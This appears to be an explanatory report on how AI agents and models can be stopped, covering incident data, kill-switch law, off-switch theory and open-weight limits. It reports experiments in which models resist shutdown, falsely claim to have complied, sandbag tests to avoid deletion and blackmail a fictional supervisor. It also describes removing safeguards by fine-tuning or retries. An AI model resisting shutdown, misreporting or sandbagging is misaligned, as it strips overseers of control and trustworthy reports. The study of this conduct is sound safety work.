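Perez also asked whether anything could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. In 340 cases, somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classified each case as lacking either the legal or institutional authority to use an existing method or a technology that had yet to be built.

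| Kind of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 506 | 126 |

Overall, authority was missing four times as often as technology, but the pattern reversed among agentic systems, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. This reversal is much less informative about software agents than it looks, because Perez's definition of "agentic" includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Of the 30 systems that lacked a technical stop, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents. A car that can't detect a hazard in time needs better sensors, while an agent like the shop's usually needs a stop flag and a gateway.

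The overall result also depends heavily on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority. Perez reasoned that the main gap was the lack of a legal duty to remove them. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is detecting such content in advance would move many of those cases to the other column.

The classifications are somewhat unreliable. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez deliberately chose 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed, rechecked them, and changed five. The database also contains only reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevented harm is unlikely to be reported, so the true share of dangerous situations that someone stops is probably higher than 20%.

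Stops were more common for agentic systems (32%) than for non-agentic ones (18%). Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. He coded only two incidents as a system resisting interruption, and neither is good evidence that the system was trying to avoid being shut down. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

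### Whether governments should have this power

The basic argument for letting public authorities order a model's withdrawal is that the developer loses revenue and customers by withdrawing it, while much of the harm from leaving it online may fall on other people. In June Anthropic judged the evidence too weak to justify a withdrawal and declined to act until it received a binding order. Even if Anthropic was right, a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether its own product is too dangerous to sell. Officials may also have intelligence that they can't share with the company.

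Lieu compares his proposed power to existing powers over contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. The comparison supports having some such authority, but agencies that recall cars rely on established safety standards and a record of defects, and AI has little of either. Lieu also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems off, but that result doesn't settle who should control the switch.

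Perez's study somewhat supports the argument, since it found 506 cases in which nobody had the authority to use an available stop. But most of these cases involved ordinary software and harms such as misinformation, so they are weak evidence for a power to withdraw the most capable models.

The first objection is that the power to shut a model off could be misused, and the June shutdown lends this some support. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity, even though that order disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. Another source told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the matter seriously. These remarks suggest that the company's attitude influenced the decision, along with the danger. The process also began with complaints from other companies, a route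 that a competitor could abuse. One person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

Opponents can also point out that the order cut off users around the world, including defenders using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did. They can argue that the evidence was thin, since the letter gave no details of the government's concern and Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of a single narrow bypass. Anthropic argues that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new models, since probably no model's safeguards are perfect.

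These objections are mostly to how the government acted, and some of the order's harshest critics still want the government to be able to order a model's withdrawal. Anthropic supports a legal process for blocking unsafe deployments, provided it is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no real bypass, but that the White House still needs to be able to demand a model's withdrawal for good reason and should get some deference in an emergency. He thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials first asked.

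Deciding how much evidence an emergency order should need is hard, because officials will often have little of it when a quick stop would do the most good. But they can justify a short stop on much weaker evidence than a long one. As a rough example, suppose a withdrawal costs users and the developer $50 million a day, and the feared attack would do $10 billion of damage. A one-day stop that prevented the attack would be worthwhile if the chance of the attack were above 0.5%. For a 19-day stop, the chance would have to be above 9.5%.

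A law could make emergency orders expire after, say, 72 hours unless an independent body reviews the evidence and renews them. Under that rule, the June order would have lapsed on the evening of 15 June, or the government would have had to show a reviewer what it knew about Fable 5 that wasn't also true of Opus 4.8.

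## Whether an agent lets itself be stopped

Most of the controls described so far work whether or not the agent cooperates. But some stops depend on what the model writes next, as when a user types "stop", a lead agent has to end its sub-agents, or a hosted workflow ends only when someone asks the agent to end it. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 that a capable agent would have a reason to keep going, and they have recently begun testing this on real models.

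### The argument step by step

A refund agent can't issue refunds once it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown serves its goal even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up this argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". It has four steps, all open to objection. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines several versions and finds gaps in each.

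1. The agent pursues a goal, meaning that it tends to choose whatever makes some outcome more likely. Some philosophers doubt that this describes AI systems well. A language model may behave this way in one task and not in another.
2. For most goals, staying switched on helps. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021 for agents that maximise their long-run average reward and can't come back from a shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent can have several goals at once. If one of them is to respect what people ask, avoiding the switch serves some goals and defeats another.
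3. The agent acts on this reason. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that training settles little about situations an agent has never met, and that most of the goals consistent with its training could favour staying on there. Thorstad objects that they treat all those goals as equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either.
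4. The agent is able to interfere. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, contrasts MuZero, a game-playing system that can't prevent its own shutdown, with an imagined robot that can disable its off switch. Whether MuZero shuts down depends only on what people want. This step therefore depends on what an agent's builders let it do.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that it would be hard to stop an agent whose actions were leading to an existential catastrophe. That claim needs a further premise, because a catastrophe would also prevent the agent from achieving most of the goals it might have. The shop has the more modest worry that its agent will finish its queue after a request to stop. If that takes two minutes, the agent will issue 240 more refunds, totalling €9,600 at €40 each.

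### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would do better to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good it would be for the person it serves. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

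- Acting at once is worth (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6, because the person allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad.

The robot gains by deferring because the person's decision gives it information it lacks. If lightning triggered the off switch half the time, regardless of whether the action was good, waiting would be worth −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational, informed person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

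This advantage disappears when the robot is certain of the action's value. If it is sure the action is worth +10, acting and deferring to a person who judges perfectly are both worth 10. If the person wrongly blocks one good action in twenty, deferring is worth only 9.5, so the robot does better to bypass her.

The table keeps the values of +10 and −20, varies the robot's confidence, and assumes that the person errs equally often in both directions.

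| Chance that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best | What the robot does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without asking |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts without asking |

A confident robot tolerates few human mistakes, and sometimes this is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car, which should not give her an off switch.

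Blocking good actions gives the robot a reason to avoid its reviewer, but approving everything does not, because deferring is then worth the same as acting. In the 90% row, deferring to a person who catches 13.6% of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, is worth 0.27 more than acting if she blocks no good ones. Blocking 3% of the good ones cancels that gain.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. The model assumes that the robot can learn the action's value only from the person. If it could learn this another way, it might do best to disable the switch, investigate and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. But today's language-model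 agents don't explicitly calculate what their owners value, so the game explains an incentive but doesn't predict what a particular model will do.

### Interrupted learning and Thornley's theorems

An agent that learns from experience can learn the wrong lesson from being interrupted. If staff halt the refund agent whenever it handles a large claim, it may learn that large claims go badly and avoid them. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods don't have this problem. These "off-policy" methods can learn how good an action is while the agent is doing something else. They learn the same best behaviour as they would without interruptions, provided that the interruptions aren't too frequent. This result is about how interruptions affect learning and doesn't show that an agent will accept them.

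Thornley's results are less encouraging. The aim is an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its job competently. Under assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning that look harmless, Thornley proves three theorems, which in rough terms are:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it.
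- An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent patient enough to be useful will pay a price now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

Suppose tampering with the button now would let the agent issue 40 extra refunds twenty steps later. An agent that discounts the future by 10% a step would give up about 5 refunds now to tamper, while a more patient agent that discounts it by 1% would give up about 33.

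One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering, not about tampering itself. Thorstad objects that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and that an agent that gives weight to people's wishes won't treat defying the request as neutral. Similarly, a dog may prefer to eat something foul but still drop it when its owner says so. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train a reliable aversion to tampering. Thorstad replies that an agent can heed an emphatic warning even if it falls well short of always doing what people want.

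Another approach is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained such agents in small grid worlds where the agents collect coins. These agents choose at random between a short run and a long one, even when they would collect far more coins in the long one. That loss of performance may be acceptable in a dangerous agent, but probably not in one that issues refunds, since the shop can simply end its process.

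### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

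When the researchers told models to allow the shutdown, the rates of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it couldn't finish its task lowered its rate to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2%. The position of the instruction in the prompt also affected the results.

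One objection is that the models had conflicting orders, because they were told both to solve the problems and to let themselves be shut down before they could. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025) tests this in a similar set-up, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each set of instructions.

| What the instructions said | Runs in which the model complied at once |
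|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |

The 7% looks worse than it is because the test counted any other action as a failure, including trying to submit the answers early. Gemini complied every time the shutdown came after it had finished the problems. The clear instructions also worked for o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs. Google DeepMind concludes that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive, but it doesn't rule out such a drive. Even perfect compliance in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

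A reader objected in a comment on the post that clear instructions only hide the worrying reasoning. If a model works out that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, and complies only because an instruction outweighs that, the instruction may not be enough on longer and harder tasks. One of the investigators replied that a model trying to finish an assigned task is different from one trying to preserve itself regardless of the task, and that the experiment isn't evidence of self-preservation. The distinction matters a great deal for predicting how future models will behave, but a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is already a problem for anyone trying to stop it.

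### Results from 2026

Newer experiments use clearer orders and more varied tasks. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) sent 63,000 stop requests to seven models. They replayed recorded sessions up to some point, inserted a request and examined the reply. Before responding, a model could check the request's digital signature to tell a real order from a forgery.

The models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in real developers' sessions. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% everywhere. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, reached 11.7% on the command-line tasks. In an earlier version of the experiment, with no signature to check, most rates on those tasks were much higher:

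| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

Ignoring an unsigned request to stop can be sensible, since a model that stops for anyone has the same weakness that led to Ash losing its files. But in the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine.

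In most failures on the two benchmark sets, the model simply issued its next command rather than refusing to stop, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss them. Some models that gave a reason put the task first or said they had nearly finished. After receiving a budget warning with an order to stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

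Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *SurvAIval*. They tested 15 models in 6,944 simulated conversations in which a person leaves the agent to decide something about itself, such as whether to shut down or hand its work to a replacement. The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of conversations, with rates by model ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Self-preservation here includes anything from protesting before complying to blocking the outcome. In about 18% of all conversations, the agent showed self-preservation and the step the person needed didn't happen.

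The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks. Biyani and colleagues gave a direct order, while Zhang and colleagues left the choice to the agent and designed the basic scenarios to encourage self-preservation. In one set of these scenarios, agents faced permanent deletion and blocked it in 24% of conversations. The figure was 12% when they faced only a restricted mode that kept their settings and data.

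Agents also resisted for reasons other than their own survival. A coding agent showed self-preservation in 10% of conversations when asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory, and in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Many people would want an agent to object in the clinic's case, but it only needed to tell the person about the notes. Agents' own survival did seem to matter on a knowledge test, where they gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion and in 5% when the score had no consequences.

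Agents still sometimes behave badly in calmer scenarios. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put 21 models in realistic work situations where nobody asked for anything harmful. Agents took a risky action 15.8% of the time in scenarios that gave them a motive to resist shutdown or restrictions, compared with 20.9% across all scenarios and 26.0% where the temptation was a shortcut. Risky actions included deceiving someone or leaking data and didn't have to interfere with a stop, so the 15.8% doesn't measure shutdown resistance. The results do suggest that these models misbehave less often when threatened with shutdown than under ordinary pressure to save effort.

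### Contrived tests and suspicious models

Critics say that such experiments put models in artificial situations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. The two earlier studies it assesses relied on staged crises in which models had explicit goals, and one left harmful action as the only way to achieve the goal. Incidents outside the laboratory add little evidence, since Perez coded only two of 1,213 as a system resisting interruption. Biyani and colleagues partly answer the criticism by using real developers' sessions, but their experiment covers only software work and a single reply, and they blocked any commands the models issued.

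Models may also suspect that they are being tested, which can distort results in either direction. Gemini's written reasoning suggested that the shutdown warning might be part of the puzzle in 33% of its failures under the original instructions, and in 89% of the smaller number that remained after a warning to comply. This suspicion may have caused some of the resistance. In another experiment, which Zhang and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it stated that it was being tested. It blackmailed a fictional supervisor in 6.5% of those runs, compared with 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real.

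In the 2026 experiments, suspicion of being tested seems to matter less. Kimi K3 identified almost every one of Zhang and colleagues' conversations as a probable test in its reasoning, yet it showed self-preservation in 29% of them. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation reduced the rate only from 68% to 60%. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge how much each session looked like a test. The developers' sessions averaged 0.79 out of 1 with the stop request included, close to the 0.81 for genuine sessions. This evidence is indirect because the judges weren't the models under test, but non-compliance persisted in the sessions that looked most real.

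These results suggest that the best current models nearly always obey a clear, verifiable order to stop, but some others ignore it often enough to matter. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to send the order would get a perfect score on their evaluation.

### A stop that doesn't need the agent's consent

Resistance in a model's output has no effect until a program carries it out or a person believes it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model without tools can only output pleas to stay on, while an agent with tools can act to keep itself running. Suppose the refund agent's model responds to a stop request with text promising to finish the queue, along with five more refund calls. If the program checks its stop flag before each call, it sends none of the five. In that case, the failure rates above measure only how often asking the model to stop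 fails, and the stop itself works whenever the program works.

This holds only if the agent's permissions don't let it keep working after it is stopped. The shop should check whether the agent can change the stop flag, schedule new runs, create credentials or start work on another machine. Few refund agents need to do any of these. Removing the permissions is also more reliable than predicting from test results which model would misuse them.

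When Zhang and colleagues asked agents to shut down a related agent, such as their own sub-agent, 70% of the cases of self-preservation involved direct interference with the shutdown. This is another reason not to rely on the lead agent's model to stop its sub-agents.

An agent can also avoid being stopped by misleading the person in charge. In 35% of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the necessary step but never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have already taken it. Staff should confirm a halt from the program's log and the payment company's records. They also shouldn't let the agent judge whether it needs stopping. When agents assessed themselves or advised on whether they should be kept, 65% of self-preservation cases were covert, such as a biased recommendation.

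Making shutdown the default also helps. When the shutdown would happen unless the agent intervened, agents objected slightly more often, but they blocked it in about 16% of conversations instead of 24%. The shop can get a similar effect by giving the agent a payment key that expires every hour unless a member of staff renews it.

Asking the model to stop is still worthwhile when an abrupt halt would leave work half done, because a cooperative model can finish a batch of addresses or report which refunds are in doubt. The operator should sign the request in a way the model can check, and truthfully describe what will happen to the agent's settings and data. The program's time limit still applies, so a model that ignores the request gains only a few seconds.

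## Why the developer's controls do not reach downloaded software

An operator can halt an agent without the model's cooperation because the operator controls the agent program, its permissions and its credentials. A developer has similar power over a model that it hosts, but not over copies that other people download and run. The argument has four steps:

1. To stop an agent, someone has to control something that the agent needs in order to continue.
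2. The developer of a hosted model controls the servers that run it, the customers' accounts, the keys that give access and the logs.
3. A downloaded copy needs none of these.
4. The developer therefore can't halt the copy, and without logs it can't see what the copy is doing either.

A developer can still ask operators to stop an agent. If it published a warning about a dangerous fault, the shop would probably switch its refund agent off. But the shop would do this with its own controls, and an operator who ignored the warning could keep its agent running.

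A downloaded copy of a model runs without its developer. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists commands that start a server on the user's own machine and send it a question, and Moonshot AI receives nothing. Once the files are on the machine, the user could disconnect it from the internet and the model would still answer.

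One example on the page may be an exception, because it lets the user's program run code that Moonshot AI keeps alongside the weights. If the program fetched the newest version of that code each time it started, Moonshot AI could affect the copy by changing the code. Users can prevent this by keeping a fixed version of the files or by working offline.

### What each control lacks

Suppose the shop moves its refund agent from a hosted model to a downloaded one, and the agent starts paying the wrong customers.

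To cancel the run, the developer would need a way to deliver the request. An interrupt to a hosted agent goes to a session on the developer's servers, but the downloaded copy has no session there. The developer probably doesn't know which machine the copy is on. Even if it did, the shop's program doesn't read any stop flag the developer can set.

Revoking a key stops a hosted model because the host checks the key on every request. A local server doesn't have to check keys, so a dummy key is enough to run gpt-oss at home. The refund agent still needs its key for the payment company, but only the shop and the payment company can cancel that key.

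Monitoring tools need data. A probe needs the model's activations, a classifier needs its text, and a search across accounts needs account records. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, so the developer receives none of this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer can't detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular case of misuse to its source. The developer can watch for misuse of its own hosted version and examine altered copies that people post publicly, but this only suggests what might be happening elsewhere. Download counts don't help much, because one person may delete the file the same day while another copies it to a hundred machines.

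Human review requires the run to pause and wait for an answer. The shop's agent program controls that pause, and the shop's employee gives the answer. The developer's reviewers have no flagged session to read and no pending action to refuse. If the shop removes the approval step, the developer won't find out.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not copies that users have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A host can also install a fix for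 every customer at once, whereas a fix for an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it.

The shop keeps all of its own controls, so it can set the stop flag, end the process and cancel the payment key as quickly as before.

### Four combinations of model and program

Whether anyone can cut off an agent built from open-source software depends on who runs the model, as the four main combinations show.

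| Model | Agent program | Who can cut off the model | Who can end the program | Can the model's developer stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by its developer | Hosted by the developer | Developer | Developer | Yes, at either point |
| Hosted by its developer | On the shop's machine | Developer | Shop | Yes, by refusing requests |
| Open-weight, rented from a cloud company | Hosted by the cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | No |
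| Open-weight, on the shop's machine | On the shop's machine | Shop | Shop | No |

OpenClaw is an open-source agent program, so users can edit its code and delete its stop phrases, step limit and approval prompts. But if the program gets its replies from a hosted Claude model, Anthropic can still refuse the next request, and the agent can then run only the tool calls it already has.

The effect may not last, because the user can point the program at another model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, so downloading it at one gigabit per second would take about three hours. Switching to a model already on disk takes minutes. The agent then moves from the second row of the table to the fourth, and Anthropic has no further control over it.

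When the shop rents an open-weight model, the cloud company can stop the agent by refusing its requests, even if the agent program runs on the shop's own machine. The model's developer can ask the cloud company to do this, as Anthropic asked Amazon to in June. But the cloud company has its own copy of the weights and could technically keep running the model without the developer's help. The developer would have to persuade every company that offers the model, and the shop could still download it.

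A developer may also host its model. Moonshot AI sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers and can cut off customers there because it runs those servers. Having trained the model does not let it cut off people who use it on servers run by others.

### Licence checks, expiry dates and required contact

Developers could try to include a control in the download, but the weights are only a long list of numbers. They do nothing until a program loads them and runs the calculation, and whoever has the files can choose or change that program.

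A licence check would make the program confirm that the user has a valid licence before loading the weights. An expiry date would make it refuse to start after a certain day. A required contact would make it ask the developer's server for permission, perhaps every hour, and halt if permission is refused or no reply comes. Each of these is a short piece of code in the loading program, so a user can delete it or load the same weights with a program without it. An expiry date is even weaker, because the user can also set the computer's clock back.

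Training the model to stop answering after a certain date wouldn't solve this, because a model has no clock. It gets the date from its prompt, which the user's program writes.

Kimi K3.1 Pro comes with its own licence, which the developer might be able to end if a company broke its terms. The developer might also be able to sue if the company kept using the model. The company would probably comply, because it can be identified and has money to lose. But the developer has to discover the use first, and even after a court judgment, the program keeps running until somebody stops it. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on use don't reliably survive when people alter a model and upload the new version.

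Such checks could still protect users who want them. If the refund agent went wrong while the shop's staff were asleep, the developer could halt it, provided the shop had left the hourly contact switched on. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that although anyone with a model's weights can bypass the filters its developer releases with it, the filters help to prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated misuse. But the required contact would also stop the shop's agent whenever the developer's server failed, and permanently if the developer went out of business, so even an honest shop might remove the check.

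A check becomes hard to remove only when the user never receives something essential. Casper and colleagues discuss three designs of this kind:

- In split deployment, the developer keeps some of the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation) on its own server.
- With homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, the developer releases an encrypted model and remains the only party that can prepare inputs for it.
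- With hardware locking, the model runs only on approved, secure machines.

Split models, homomorphic encryption and hardware locking all have serious practical problems. A split model has to exchange data with the developer for every token it produces. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, a reply of 1,000 tokens would take 50 seconds longer. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to hold back. Existing homomorphic methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. Hardware locking needs specialised equipment that many users don't have. Tse and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated encrypted weights, with keys managed in the processor, on a frontier model.

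Even if these designs worked well, they would not let developers stop an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues don't count them as open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. They suggest using these designs as intermediate steps before a full release. A developer can stop the model this way only while it keeps an essential piece, and it loses that power once it releases the whole model.

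### Training a model to accept being stopped

The developer could instead try to put the control into the weights by training the model to shut down when asked. The best current models nearly always obey a clear, signed order to stop. But the developer has no connection to a downloaded copy, so it can't send the order. The training would mainly help the shop, which can.

A trained-in willingness to stop would last only as long as users wanted it to, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Most research on how well trained-in safeguards survive fine-tuning concerns refusals of harmful requests and the removal of dangerous knowledge. A willingness to stop would be part of the weights in the same way, so the results are a reasonable guide to how long it would last, though not a direct test.

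According to Casper and colleagues, further training has repeatedly undone the leading methods for protecting downloadable models from tampering within dozens of steps, each of which is one small adjustment to the weights. Designers of more resistant methods often report that these withstand thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred steps. Even if a defence lasted thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to undo it. Tse and colleagues cite one study in which as few as ten unrelated examples restored knowledge that a model had supposedly lost.

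Some safeguards fail without any further training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested downloadable models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, the testers got past the refusal by retrying the task a few times.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained without text on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models with safeguards added after training. But filtering works by withholding knowledge, and a model's willingness to stop doesn't depend on what it doesn't know. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering gives lasting protection for whole fields of science, but not for simpler tendencies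 such as refusing harmful requests. Willingness to stop is probably more like those tendencies than like knowledge of a scientific field.

Fine-tuning could also accidentally remove a model's tendency to stop when asked. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. If the shop fine-tunes its model on past conversations about refunds, it should test again whether the model still stops on request.

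Most users don't have the skill to remove safeguards from a large model, but one capable team can do it and upload the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Taking the files down

A developer that regrets a release can delete the files from its download page, which prevents new downloads there but doesn't affect the copies people already have. At a rate of 3 million downloads a month, a model would be downloaded about 100,000 times in a single day online. Anyone with a copy could upload the files again under another name. Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face have so many models to check that they can struggle to find and remove the ones that break their rules.

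The developer's best opportunity to act is therefore before it publishes the weights. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first. Z.AI then offered it as a hosted service and published the weights only after further safety checks. Until that last step, Z.AI could have switched the model off.

Moonshot AI took a different precaution before releasing its model's weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and deliberately reduced it. The research on durability gives reason to doubt that this reduction would survive a determined effort to reverse it. A developer can test this before release by trying to retrain its own model for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues knew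 of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so.

### How capable downloadable models are

Losing control of copies would matter less if the best models could not be downloaded. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. According to Willison, no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close to the leading models before.

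The gap soon widened again as companies released new closed models. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (4 December 2026) puts Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index. On a separate measure, Kimi matched one closed US model within 93 days.

Results on agent tasks are mixed. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from a Chinese technology news site, that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of command-line work, almost the same as Opus 5.5's 66.4%. In a ranking of agents' performance in real users' sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall.

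Hacking ability is the most worrying capability to release in a model that can't be recalled. AISI found in July that the leading downloadable models were about 4 to 7 months behind closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from the previous November, at an estimated cost of $46 a run instead of $85. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company.

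AISI and its US counterpart later tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was the best open-weight model so far at hacking tasks, though far behind the leading US models. Its safeguards didn't block the development of exploits.

This lag limits what a government can achieve by ordering a developer to withdraw a hosted model. If downloadable models match the withdrawn one a few months later, ordering their developers to withdraw them would not affect copies already downloaded. Withdrawing the hosted model would still give defenders time, which AISI thinks they should use to prepare.

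Hardware also limits who can use the largest models. At full precision, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are about 5.6 terabytes. Holding even the compressed version in memory takes at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among people with substantial money and expertise. Smaller models are much easier to run. A model with 20 billion parameters needs about 10 gigabytes at the same compression, so it fits on a good laptop, and it may be good enough for an agent that looks up orders and issues refunds.

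### How laws treat open weights

Legislators have mostly accepted that developers can't stop downloaded copies. The AI Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that operate a covered system and make it available through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", among other conditions. A developer that only publishes weights does neither in the ordinary sense.

Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, confirmed this reading in August. He said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office. He called these models "a difficult problem" because people can change whatever they want after downloading them, but he did not rule out making them part of an alert system later. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its current session ends, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu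 Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.

The bill could still apply to some uses of an open-weight model. A cloud company that rented one to customers and earned enough from it would have to be able to shut down the copies on its own servers. Moonshot AI would have to be able to do the same for its hosted version. A company that ran a copy only for itself would not be covered, since it would not be offering the model to a third party.

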